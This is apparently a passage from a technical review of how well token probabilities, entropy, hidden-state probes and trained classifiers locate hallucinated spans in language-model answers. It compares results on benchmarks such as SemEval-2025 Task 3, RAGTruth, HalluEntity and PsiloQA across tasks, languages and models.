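*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* reports a more controlled test. The team asked GPT-4o-mini to copy out the false parts of each English answer, and software then located those words in the answer. Without retrieved evidence, this method had an IoU of 0.44 and a rank correlation of 0.43. When the team supplied text found by searching for the question, the figures rose to 0.56 and 0.52.

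Evidence therefore added 0.12 to the IoU with the same model and basic method. But even without evidence, GPT-4o-mini scored well above the 0.35 for marking everything, and above the entries in the table that relied mainly on token probabilities. A capable model can evidently use its own knowledge to find many errors when asked directly. The prompt also told GPT-4o-mini what to look for, while a token probability is only an indirect sign of an error.

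Retrieved text helps only if the software can turn a detected error into the right span. The UCSC team tried another version that converted the evidence into a network of people, places and relations and checked each fact in the answer against it. Its IoU was 0.22, far below the score for marking everything. According to the team's analysis, this version identified false facts reasonably well but often mapped them to the wrong words.

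Other teams' results also varied with how they used the evidence. *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes prompted models and token classifiers, with and without Wikipedia text. Its token classifier with Wikipedia text came eleventh in French with an IoU of 0.519, against 0.454 for the baseline of marking everything. HalluRAG-RUG and RaggedyFive used retrieval but scored below the baseline in English, at 0.309 and 0.315.

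*MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a strong entry that works without a detector trained on labelled spans. Prompted language models propose the spans, and an ensemble of models verifies them. The system came first in Arabic and Basque, with IoUs of 0.670 and 0.613, compared with 0.361 and 0.367 for marking all the text as hallucinated. It came sixth in English, with 0.531.

The UCSC team also marked the English validation answers by hand. Its members averaged an IoU of 0.43 against the official marks, and the best of them reached 0.48, while the team's best system reached 0.57. The team suggests that its members lacked the exact reference pages and may have followed different guidelines. A detector's IoU on this test therefore depends partly on having the right source and marking spans as the official annotators did.

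## Which words do the scores misjudge, and why?

Probability scores often catch the first word of an error and miss the rest. They also flag correct names and become less sensitive towards the end of a sentence, where errors are most common. An overall figure, such as the AUROC of 0.57 for negative log-likelihood on HalluEntity, averages over all these cases.

### The first token of an error

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured how well token scores work at each position within a marked span. They used the RAGTruth answers from Mistral-7B and three Llama 2 models, which contain 6,857 marked spans. They recomputed each token's logits, the raw values that a model converts into probabilities.

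They then grouped the hallucinated tokens by their position in the span and calculated the AUROC for each group against the correct tokens. For first tokens, entropy and perplexity came close to 0.8 with all four models. For later tokens, every signal they tried was only slightly above 0.5. The median span has six to eight tokens, so these scores barely separate most hallucinated tokens from correct ones.

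The AUROC over all hallucinated tokens is the average of the groups' values, weighted by size. If every span had seven tokens, with 0.80 for the first and, say, 0.52 for the other six, the overall figure would be

(0.80 + 6 × 0.52) / 7 = 0.56

Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, reports 0.55 for entropy over all the words of RAGTruth's test answers. The entropy came from TinyLlama, a small model that wrote none of those answers.

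Even for an error's first token, an AUROC of 0.8 leaves many false alarms. RAGTruth answers average about 130 words, so in a typical answer with a single short error, about 25 correct words should score higher than the error's first word. This fits Qiao and colleagues' earlier finding that the pair of words with the lowest confidence overlapped a marked span in only one in seven hallucinated answers.

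When Snel and Oh calculated the AUROC for each answer separately, the average showed the same pattern, but the first-token result "varies heavily" from answer to answer. They show this spread only as error bars, without giving a number. Some of it must come from small samples, because the answers with hallucinations have about two marked spans each, so an answer's first-token AUROC depends on about two first tokens.

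The comparison may also overstate the result for the first token. A false phrase usually begins where the model introduces new information, whereas correct text includes many easily predicted tokens from the middle of words and phrases. Snel and Oh examined correct tokens by position, but they counted from the start of the answer, not the start of each phrase. Some of the 0.8 could therefore come from the token's position at the start of a phrase, whether or not the phrase is false.

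### Why the rest looks confident

Several towns may be plausible before the model names Lovelace's birthplace, but once it has written "Bristol", "port city" and "England" follow naturally. Savelli and colleagues' system marked "Black" but missed "Forest" for the same reason.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found this pattern in short answers to factual questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, entropy was highest at the first token of the answer and then fell sharply. First-token entropy separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as average entropy over the whole answer, while entropy at the second and third tokens did much worse. Across 16 models, the AUROC of first-token entropy ranged from about 0.6 to 0.85 on English questions. This test compares first tokens only with other first tokens, so the difficulty of starting a phrase can't explain the result.

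They also supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. The model then corrected between a fifth and a half of its errors on answers of two or more tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy. The experiment shows how strongly the first token steers what follows, but it doesn't prove that the model knew the rest of the answer, because the correct token gives part of it away.

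Models that reason about images show a similar jump. *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) examines 270 such reasoning texts and reports that entropy rises by an average of 0.245 at the start of an error, compared with 0.012 at random points in correct texts. Entropy then drops sharply at the next token, although the errors typically continue for 50 to 70 tokens.

### How the mean hides the first token

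Suppose an annotator marks all of "Bristol, a port city in England" as unsupported, and the scoring model splits it into seven tokens. The table compares invented negative log-likelihoods for this phrase and a correct phrase of the same length.

| Phrase | Token scores | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bristol, a port city in England" (wrong) | 4.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.90 | 4.0 |
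| "the only legitimate child of Lord Byron" (correct) | 1.3, 1.6, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2, 1.6, 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.6 |

Taking the mean makes the correct phrase look more doubtful than the wrong one. Taking the maximum ranks the wrong phrase as more doubtful, but only if the software is given the phrase boundaries. If it has to find the span itself with a threshold of 2, it marks only "Bristol", which is 7 of the span's 31 characters and gives an IoU of 0.23.

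Obeso and colleagues built the maximum into the training of their probes, which did well on entities with known boundaries. Another option is to score only the first token. Gabriel and Wang (2026) tested this in *The First Token Knows* on short answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Entropy at the first meaningful token did as well as, or slightly better than, comparing ten extra answers. They warn that the method has limits for confident errors and long texts. In a long text, the software would also have to find where each new fact begins.

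Even at that token, entropy may measure the wrong thing, because a model can divide its probability between several wordings of the same answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) therefore groups tokens by concept before measuring how probability is divided, and reports that the grouped probability is the more relevant signal in short answers. Claim-Conditioned Probability has a similar aim.

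### Carrying evidence along the span

Snel and Oh suggest that hidden states or a combination of signals might work better, and later studies have tested both. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained classifiers on hidden states to recognise first tokens and later tokens separately. On answers from SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), a small neural network had an AUROC of 0.90 for first tokens and 0.72 for later ones. Later tokens were still harder to recognise, but the classifier did much better than chance on them.

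These figures come from a single training run. A classifier could also partly succeed on first tokens by learning where phrases usually start. First tokens of errors made up only 2.4% of all tokens in this test, and the best F1 for finding them was only 0.35.

*CORTEX* smooths its scores because hallucinated tokens come in runs. It recalculates each token's score from the scores of the whole answer, using a probability of 0.993 that neighbouring tokens have the same label. On RAGTruth's question-answering part, with hidden states from Qwen3-8B, smoothing raised CORTEX's average precision from 0.53 to 0.59. It also raised that of two other detectors, SAPLMA (0.42 to 0.51) and RAGLens (0.46 to 0.51). However, smoothing can merge separate errors and mark the correct words between them as hallucinated.

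Smoothing would probably not make entropy a good detector. If three neighbouring tokens score 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, the formula treats the lone high score as noise and lowers it to about 0.11. Smoothing would therefore hide an error in which only the first token scores high. It helps the trained detectors because they also give high scores to many of the later tokens. *CORTEX* does not report smoothing for negative log-likelihood, whose AUROC of 0.47 in the same test was slightly worse than guessing.

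Itkin instead trained a network to learn how evidence spreads across words. In RAGTruth, the word after a hallucinated word is also hallucinated 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a correct word. The network reads the whole answer in both directions and receives 33 features for each word, including its overlap with the source, an NLI model's output and TinyLlama's probabilities. It had an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.73 for a linear classifier that used the same features but scored each word separately. With the words in random order, the network's AUROC was only 0.79.

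Word order therefore helps, but the experiment doesn't show that the network carries the first word's entropy forward. Features from the text alone gave an AUROC of 0.83, and adding the NLI verdicts and token probabilities raised it by only about 0.01. The network also finds the region of an error more easily than its beginning. Its average score was already 0.50 just before a span started and rose to only 0.62 by the fifteenth word.

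Snel and Oh also suggest that future work study the last token of a span, which might help locate the end of an error.

### Errors late in the sentence

In HalluEntity, the hallucination rate rises from 9% in the first six words of a sentence to 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six. Yeh and colleagues found that negative log-likelihood falls instead. It is high at the start, where many continuations are plausible, and drops as the earlier words narrow the choice. At a fixed threshold, it therefore flags more correct words early in the sentence and misses more hallucinated ones late.

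In a sentence about the footballer Fernandinho, negative log-likelihood scores "Fernandinho began" higher than the later phrase "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005". Focus carries uncertainty from earlier words to later ones. It catches errors at the end of the sentence by linking them to the earlier phrase "Ukrainian club", which is also marked as hallucinated.

Yeh and colleagues found that Focus misses fewer errors as the sentence goes on but also flags more correct words, because a word can attend to a doubtful phrase and still be right. They propose passing on doubt adaptively, but did not test a way to do it. Itkin's network learns something similar, but it has not been compared with Focus on HalluEntity.

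Any detector that gives later words higher scores may look better than it is. In 18-word sentences with the hallucination rates above, scoring each word only by whether it is among the first, middle or last six would give an AUROC of about 0.67. That is as high as SAR's result on HalluEntity's entities, although this rule uses neither the words nor the probabilities.

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows the same problem in practice for image captions. It finds that an object's position in the caption is alone a competitive predictor of hallucination, and that several detectors using a model's internal values depend on position. A repair for late errors should therefore beat a baseline that uses only position.

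### Names and other informative words

Names and similar expressions are wrong more often than other words. In HalluEntity, the hallucination rate exceeds 30% for many types of name, compared with 18.2% for words outside these expressions. Names of people are an exception at 13.4%, probably because the prompts gave ChatGPT the name of the person to write about. Ordinary nouns (33.6%) and adjectives (28.9%) are also often wrong, so a detector that checked only names would miss many errors.

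Each score handles these words differently:

- **Negative log-likelihood** flags many correct names, because a specific name can be improbable even when it is right.
- **SAR** raises the fewest false alarms on most types of words but misses the most errors, especially in names. In one biography, it gives the second "Santa Cruz" a low score because removing either "Santa" or "Cruz" barely changes the sentence embedding.
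- **Focus** misses few wrong names but flags many correct ones, including "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale". With verbs and adverbs it does the reverse, raising few false alarms and missing many errors.

Removing the whole name at once might not solve SAR's problem, because the other "Santa Cruz" would still be in the text. The software might have to remove every mention of a name to measure how much the name matters. Yeh and colleagues don't test either change.

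Yeh and colleagues propose using more linguistic properties to decide which words matter. Focus's keyword filter is already a partial test of that idea. It picks out words worth checking but still produces false alarms, because it can't distinguish correct names from wrong ones. Yeh and colleagues therefore also recommend using information from the model's internal states. Obeso and colleagues' probes do this successfully on other long answers, but that study doesn't test them on HalluEntity.

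### When errors are rare

On HalluEntity biographies with few errors, the best F1 drops to about 0.2. Much of this drop would occur even if the scores separated true and false entities equally well in every biography.

At its best threshold with Llama3-8B, Focus flags 66% of the hallucinated entities and about 19% of the correct ones. The table shows what would happen if those rates held while the share of hallucinated entities changed.

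| Hallucinated entities | Precision | F1 | F1 for marking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 15% | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

When few words are hallucinated, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. AUROC doesn't show this, because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. Itkin's network has an AUROC of 0.84 on RAGTruth, where 5.6% of words are hallucinated. In one set of runs with a threshold of 0.5, it found 65% of the hallucinated words, but only 16% of the words it flagged were hallucinated.

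Min and colleagues consider average precision more informative than AUROC when hallucinated tokens are sparse, but their evaluation uses only incorrect answers. In everyday use, a detector also scores fully correct answers, where every flagged word is a false alarm, so its precision would be lower at the same threshold.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more errors. Better evidence can reduce both false alarms and missed errors, and the results on RAGTruth's question-answering part suggest that it does when the software has a source to check. With Qwen3-8B, *CORTEX* reports an average precision of 0.59 for its own detector, which compares the model's hidden states with and without the source, against 0.05 for negative log-likelihood. The detector also learned from labelled spans, so the source doesn't account for the whole difference.

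## Do the results hold for other tasks, languages and models?

Trained detectors usually lose little accuracy on text from other models, but they often do worse on a new kind of text or under different marking rules. The accuracy of probability scores depends heavily on the task. For example, entropy works well on short trivia answers but poorly on long ones.

### From translation to open answers

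Researchers used token probabilities to judge machine translations before using them to judge chatbots' answers. Judging a translation without a correct version to compare it with is called quality estimation. Fomicheva and colleagues found in 2020 that a translation model's own probabilities are a useful guide to the quality of whole sentences. Rykov and colleagues cite that work as the source of the token-probability score they test on PsiloQA.

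Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, tested such scores on single words in three datasets covering 12 translation directions. In two datasets, an error is any text that a human editor changed. In the third, WMT24, it is a span that an annotator marked. The table gives average precision (AP).

| Score | DivEMT (Wikipedia) | WMT24 (mixed texts) | QE4PE (social posts, biomedical abstracts) |
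|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Entropy | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Variance of negative log-likelihood | 0.47 | not tested | 0.26 |
| XCOMET-XXL, a trained detector | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| One human editor against another | not available | not available | 0.28 |

For the variance score, the translation model processes the text ten times with random parts of the network switched off. A word scores high if its probability changes a lot between runs.

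The plain scores beat random ones by a modest margin, as they do on HalluEntity. XCOMET has a higher AP than the average human editor, but it can rank words by degree, while an editor only marks them yes or no. The editors have a higher best-threshold F1, at 0.41 to XCOMET's 0.37.

QE4PE has six sets of edits for each language. When Sarti and colleagues used only one set, the confidence intervals of the best scores largely overlapped, so the choice of editor could change the ranking. HalluEntity and PsiloQA each have only one set of marks, so small differences between scores on them are uncertain for the same reason.

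A translation model is always given the source text, and the translation only has to match that text. If a French text gives Lovelace's birthplace as "Londres", the model should give nearly all the probability to "London". In open question answering there is no source text, so the probability of "London" depends on what the model learned in training.

A summary has a source, but the source may be long and doesn't determine which fact the summary should mention next, so entropy can be high just before an accurate sentence. When a model answers from retrieved documents, one of them may be wrong. If that document gives Lovelace's birthplace as Bristol, a model that relies on it will give "Bristol" a high probability, and the error will get a low hallucination score.

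Summaries seem to be harder than question answering. On RAGTruth, Lowest Span Confidence was slightly better than guessing for question answering and no better than guessing for summaries. In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) also found question answering consistently easier than dialogue summarisation. Their evidence is less direct, because they inserted the errors on purpose and asked language models to name the type of error rather than mark the words.

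### Short answers, long answers and mathematics

Obeso and colleagues tested whether linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B carry over between short trivia answers and long factual ones. Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of trivia-trained probes on the trivia test. Probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, however many trivia examples they had.

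A detector's success on short trivia questions is weak evidence that it will work on a biography or a legal summary. This is inconvenient, because trivia answers take much less work to label. Each answer in the trivia data has one labelled entity, but a long answer has many, and a probe has to distinguish true ones from false ones within the same text.

The table gives AUROC for two other kinds of answer. The main probes had seen trivia questions in training but no mathematics.

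| Answers | Model | Negative log-likelihood | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Trivia | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

For the 8B model, entropy's AUROC is 0.94 on trivia but 0.74 on LongFact's long answers. The linear probe's AUROC drops much less, from 0.92 to 0.85.

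The mathematics result is impressive for probes trained on names, dates and citations. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the linear probe for the 70B model caught 69% of wrong solutions, while the best uncertainty score caught 43%. But each solution gets the score of its highest-scoring token, so the test doesn't show whether the probe found the faulty step. Longer solutions also have more tokens that could score high, so if the models wrote more on problems they got wrong, length alone would explain part of the result.

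Obeso and colleagues list errors that their training doesn't target, including false relations between two real things and statements that contradict a supplied document. Their tests therefore don't show how well the probes would check summaries against their source documents.

### Reasoning, code and tool output

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which these models hallucinated more than other models on factual tests such as SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

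Reasoning step by step may also make errors harder to detect. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) prompted both ordinary and reasoning models to reason this way. The models hallucinated less often, but various detection methods became less effective. One likely reason is that the reasoning already contains an answer, so the model gives that answer a high probability when repeating it at the end, even if it is wrong.

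A detector could check the reasoning steps themselves. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses hidden states to judge each step and the whole chain so far. It warns against averaging the hidden states of all tokens, because the earlier text then hides what the latest step adds. In a chain of 1,000 tokens, a final step of 20 tokens would make up only 2% of the average. The method assumes that hallucination usually persists from one step to the next, and it judges steps rather than words.

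Min and colleagues score individual tokens. They trained their detector on mathematics solutions written by GPT-4o-mini, then tested it on programming problems and on answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash. They later added code to the training data. The table gives token F1 out of 100 on wrong answers, and the share of tokens the detector flagged in correct answers.

| Test | Writer | F1, mathematics training | F1, with code added | False flags, mathematics training | False flags, with code added |
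|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 64.6 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Code-Elo | GPT-4o-mini | 49.4 | 73.6 | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| LiveCodeBench-Lite | GPT-4o-mini | 41.3 | 70.2 | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| Math-500 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.4 | 42.5 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Code-Elo | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.4 | 68.2 | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| LiveCodeBench-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.6 | 56.8 | 2.4% | 10.0% |

Training the detector on code made it much better at finding hallucinations in code, though it also flagged more correct code. Detection hardly improved on Gemini's mathematics solutions, even though Min and colleagues had also collected some for the new training data, so adding examples from the same model evidently doesn't always help much.

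They also tried a method that takes less compute, merging the weights of separately trained detectors. On GPT-4o-mini's answers, the merged detectors had an F1 of 63 to 68 for code, but for mathematics the F1 fell from 65 to between 41 and 50. One of them flagged 73% of the tokens in Gemini's correct mathematics solutions.

Existing detectors do badly on the answers of coding agents, which are programs that edit code and run tools. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) tested an older LettuceDetect model trained for answers based on documents. Its F1 for marking spans was 0.17, compared with 0.60 for a new detector with 2 billion parameters. Large general models asked to find the spans reached an F1 of at most 0.22.

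The old detector has a much higher F1, 0.68, when it only has to decide whether an answer contains any error. But that is only 0.01 above the F1 of another detector in the same test, MiniCheck-7B, whose recall of 1.00 and precision of 0.50 are what flagging every answer would give if half of them had errors.

Probability scores also have a limit on code that better tuning can't remove. *SPLASH* (2026) concerns programs that pass every functional test but fail a security test. For example, a program might build a database query by pasting in whatever the user typed, which works but lets an attacker run other commands. If this pattern is common enough in a model's training data, the model will write it with almost no uncertainty. *SPLASH* argues mathematically that when a model writes a statement with near-zero entropy, any score based on the model's token probabilities carries almost no information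 about whether the statement is secure.

That argument doesn't cover hidden states. *CoHalLo* (2025) uses the hidden layers of four code models, including CodeBERT and CodeT5, to find hallucinated lines, which are coarser units than words, and reports good results on its own dataset.

### Scoring another model's text

Obeso and colleagues also tested their probes on text by other models. For each of five models from four families, they trained a probe with adapters on the model's own answers, then used it on answers by the other four. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on the model's own answers.

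A probe for Mistral-Small-24B also did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as on Mistral's own, with differences of at most 0.02. Reusing one model's labelled answers for another could save a lot of labelling. However, all the labels came from Claude, so any bias in its labelling that affected both models' answers would also carry over and make the transfer look better than it is.

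Probes on larger models did better whichever model wrote the text, although they also had more adapter parameters. All the probes did worse on larger models' answers. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model may state correct facts that a smaller one has never learned.

A larger scoring model brings no such benefit for plain probability scores. Yeh and colleagues scored ChatGPT's biographies in HalluEntity with 17 models, including a smaller and a larger model from each of six families. Across the five scores they tested, the AUROC changed by less than 0.01 in 25 of the 30 comparisons between the smaller and larger models, and the larger model did worse in 20. Phi-2, which has only 2.7 billion parameters, gave the best results for four of the five scores.

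Only Focus with Gemma 2 clearly improved. Yeh and colleagues report a gain of 0.12 in AUROC, but in their tables AUROC rises by 0.036, from 0.744 to 0.780, and AP rises by 0.116.

A score from another model measures how unlikely each word is under that model, not how uncertain the model that wrote the text was. Suppose ChatGPT writes that Lovelace was born in Bristol, giving "Bristol" a probability of 0.9, while Llama3-8B gives it only 0.02. The word gets a high score, which is justified if Llama has learned that Lovelace was born in London. But Llama may give an equally low probability to a correct fact it never learned, or to a phrase that it would be more likely to generate in other words.

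Entropy had a higher AP than negative log-likelihood with all 17 models, by between 0.002 and 0.046, even though negative log-likelihood should have an advantage because it, unlike entropy, depends on the word ChatGPT wrote. Both scores seem to be high where a fact is hard to predict, and knowing which word was written seems to add little evidence about whether it is wrong.

Scoring ChatGPT's text with other models is probably not the main reason for the weak results. When Fadeeva and colleagues scored claims in GPT-3.5-turbo's biographies with that model's own probabilities, the highest entropy had an AUROC of 0.53. On HalluEntity, the 17 outside models had entropy AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.66. The first test scored claims and the second scored entities, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that ChatGPT's own probabilities would have solved the problem.

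### Between languages

Rykov and colleagues trained the multilingual encoder mmBERT once on all 14 languages of PsiloQA together and once on each language separately. On PsiloQA's own test set, joint training gave a higher AP in every language and a higher IoU in all but English. The average IoU rose from 54.8 to 62.3 out of 100. German, which has the fewest examples (about 1,500), gained the most, from 39.7 to 55.0. English, which has nearly 23,000 examples, lost 1.4 points.

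The joint detector had seen examples of every test language, so this doesn't show how it would do in a new one.

They then tested the same detectors on Mu-SHROOM, in which people marked the hallucinated spans. Joint training raised the IoU in 12 of the 14 languages, but lowered it slightly in English and from 61.7 to 51.7 in Finnish. The table also shows the IoU for marking everything as hallucinated.

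| Language | PsiloQA, separate | PsiloQA, joint | Mu-SHROOM, separate | Mu-SHROOM, joint | Mu-SHROOM, mark everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 45.7 | 58.1 | 47.2 | 65.9 | 36 |
| English | 72.1 | 70.7 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 35 |
| Spanish | 55.1 | 66.2 | 31.3 | 45.3 | 19 |
| Swedish | 62.7 | 66.2 | 33.6 | 49.5 | 54 |
| Chinese | 51.6 | 61.6 | 31.1 | 38.2 | 48 |

In Swedish and Chinese, the joint detector did well on PsiloQA, but on Mu-SHROOM it did worse than marking everything. Its ranking in Swedish was still good, with an AP of 74.7, so the problem is more likely how much text is marked. Mu-SHROOM's annotators marked 54% of the average Swedish answer. In PsiloQA, the share was probably closer to 27%, which is the IoU of two of the probability scores. If so, a detector trained on PsiloQA would learn to mark too little for Mu-SHROOM.

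Abdaljalil and colleagues also found differences between languages when they tested general language models on English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. Accuracy was highest in English and lowest in Hindi.

### Between datasets

To compare training data, Rykov and colleagues fine-tuned mmBERT on RAGTruth's question-answering part, on English PsiloQA, or on both. They tested each version on three other English datasets. The third, FAVA-Bench, was built to test how well systems detect and correct several types of error.

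| Test set | Measure | Trained on RAGTruth | Trained on PsiloQA | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM | IoU | 40.3 | 58.5 | 55.9 |
| Mu-SHROOM | AP | 46.5 | 70.2 | 67.3 |
| HalluEntity | IoU | 28.1 | 30.8 | 25.5 |
| HalluEntity | AP | 40.9 | 56.3 | 63.4 |
| FAVA-Bench | IoU | 14.5 | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| FAVA-Bench | AP | 18.6 | 23.1 | 17.4 |

After training on RAGTruth, the detector's IoU on Mu-SHROOM was only about five points above the score for marking everything. Training on PsiloQA worked far better, but PsiloQA closely resembles Mu-SHROOM: both use questions written from Wikipedia and answers from the same models. English PsiloQA also has several times as many examples as the RAGTruth part. The score of 58.5 is therefore evidence of transfer only to a similar test.

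FAVA-Bench is harder. Rykov and colleagues got an IoU near 14 with every training set they used, and they think the task itself may differ too much.

On HalluEntity, ranking and marking again did not improve together. Adding RAGTruth to PsiloQA raised the AP by seven points but lowered the IoU by five. Choosing a new threshold on a few labelled biographies might recover some of the lost IoU.

Evaluation methods for whole answers are just as unstable across datasets. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six sets of hallucination metrics, including word overlap, NLI classifiers and GPT-4 as a judge. All of them score whole answers, so the results don't show how well any would mark single words.

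GPT-4 was the only metric that agreed consistently with human judgement. A classifier called Critic scored 0.83 on one set of dialogues and 0.49 on another, where guessing gives 0.50 to 0.56. GPT-4 averaged 0.74 over five sets. The metrics also correlated only weakly with one another.

Kulkarni and colleagues found that two metrics had labelled every response as hallucinated in some sets of dialogues. Most responses in those sets were hallucinated, so the two metrics appeared to detect hallucinations and to agree with the better metrics.

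The study covers 37 language models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, but the comparison with human judgement used older answers that people had already labelled. Kulkarni and colleagues used the 37 models' answers on two other datasets to study the effects of model size, training and decoding.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

The largest model in the probe tests above is Llama-3.3-70B. Outside researchers can't run the same tests on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI provides token probabilities for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only when reasoning is off, so nobody outside the company can check whether probability scores work on the answers these models give after reasoning.

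Detectors that need only the text can still be used on closed models. Min and colleagues' detector worked well on mathematics written by Claude 3.5 Haiku but less well on mathematics written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, so good results on one closed model don't guarantee good results on another. Both models are much older than those now in use.
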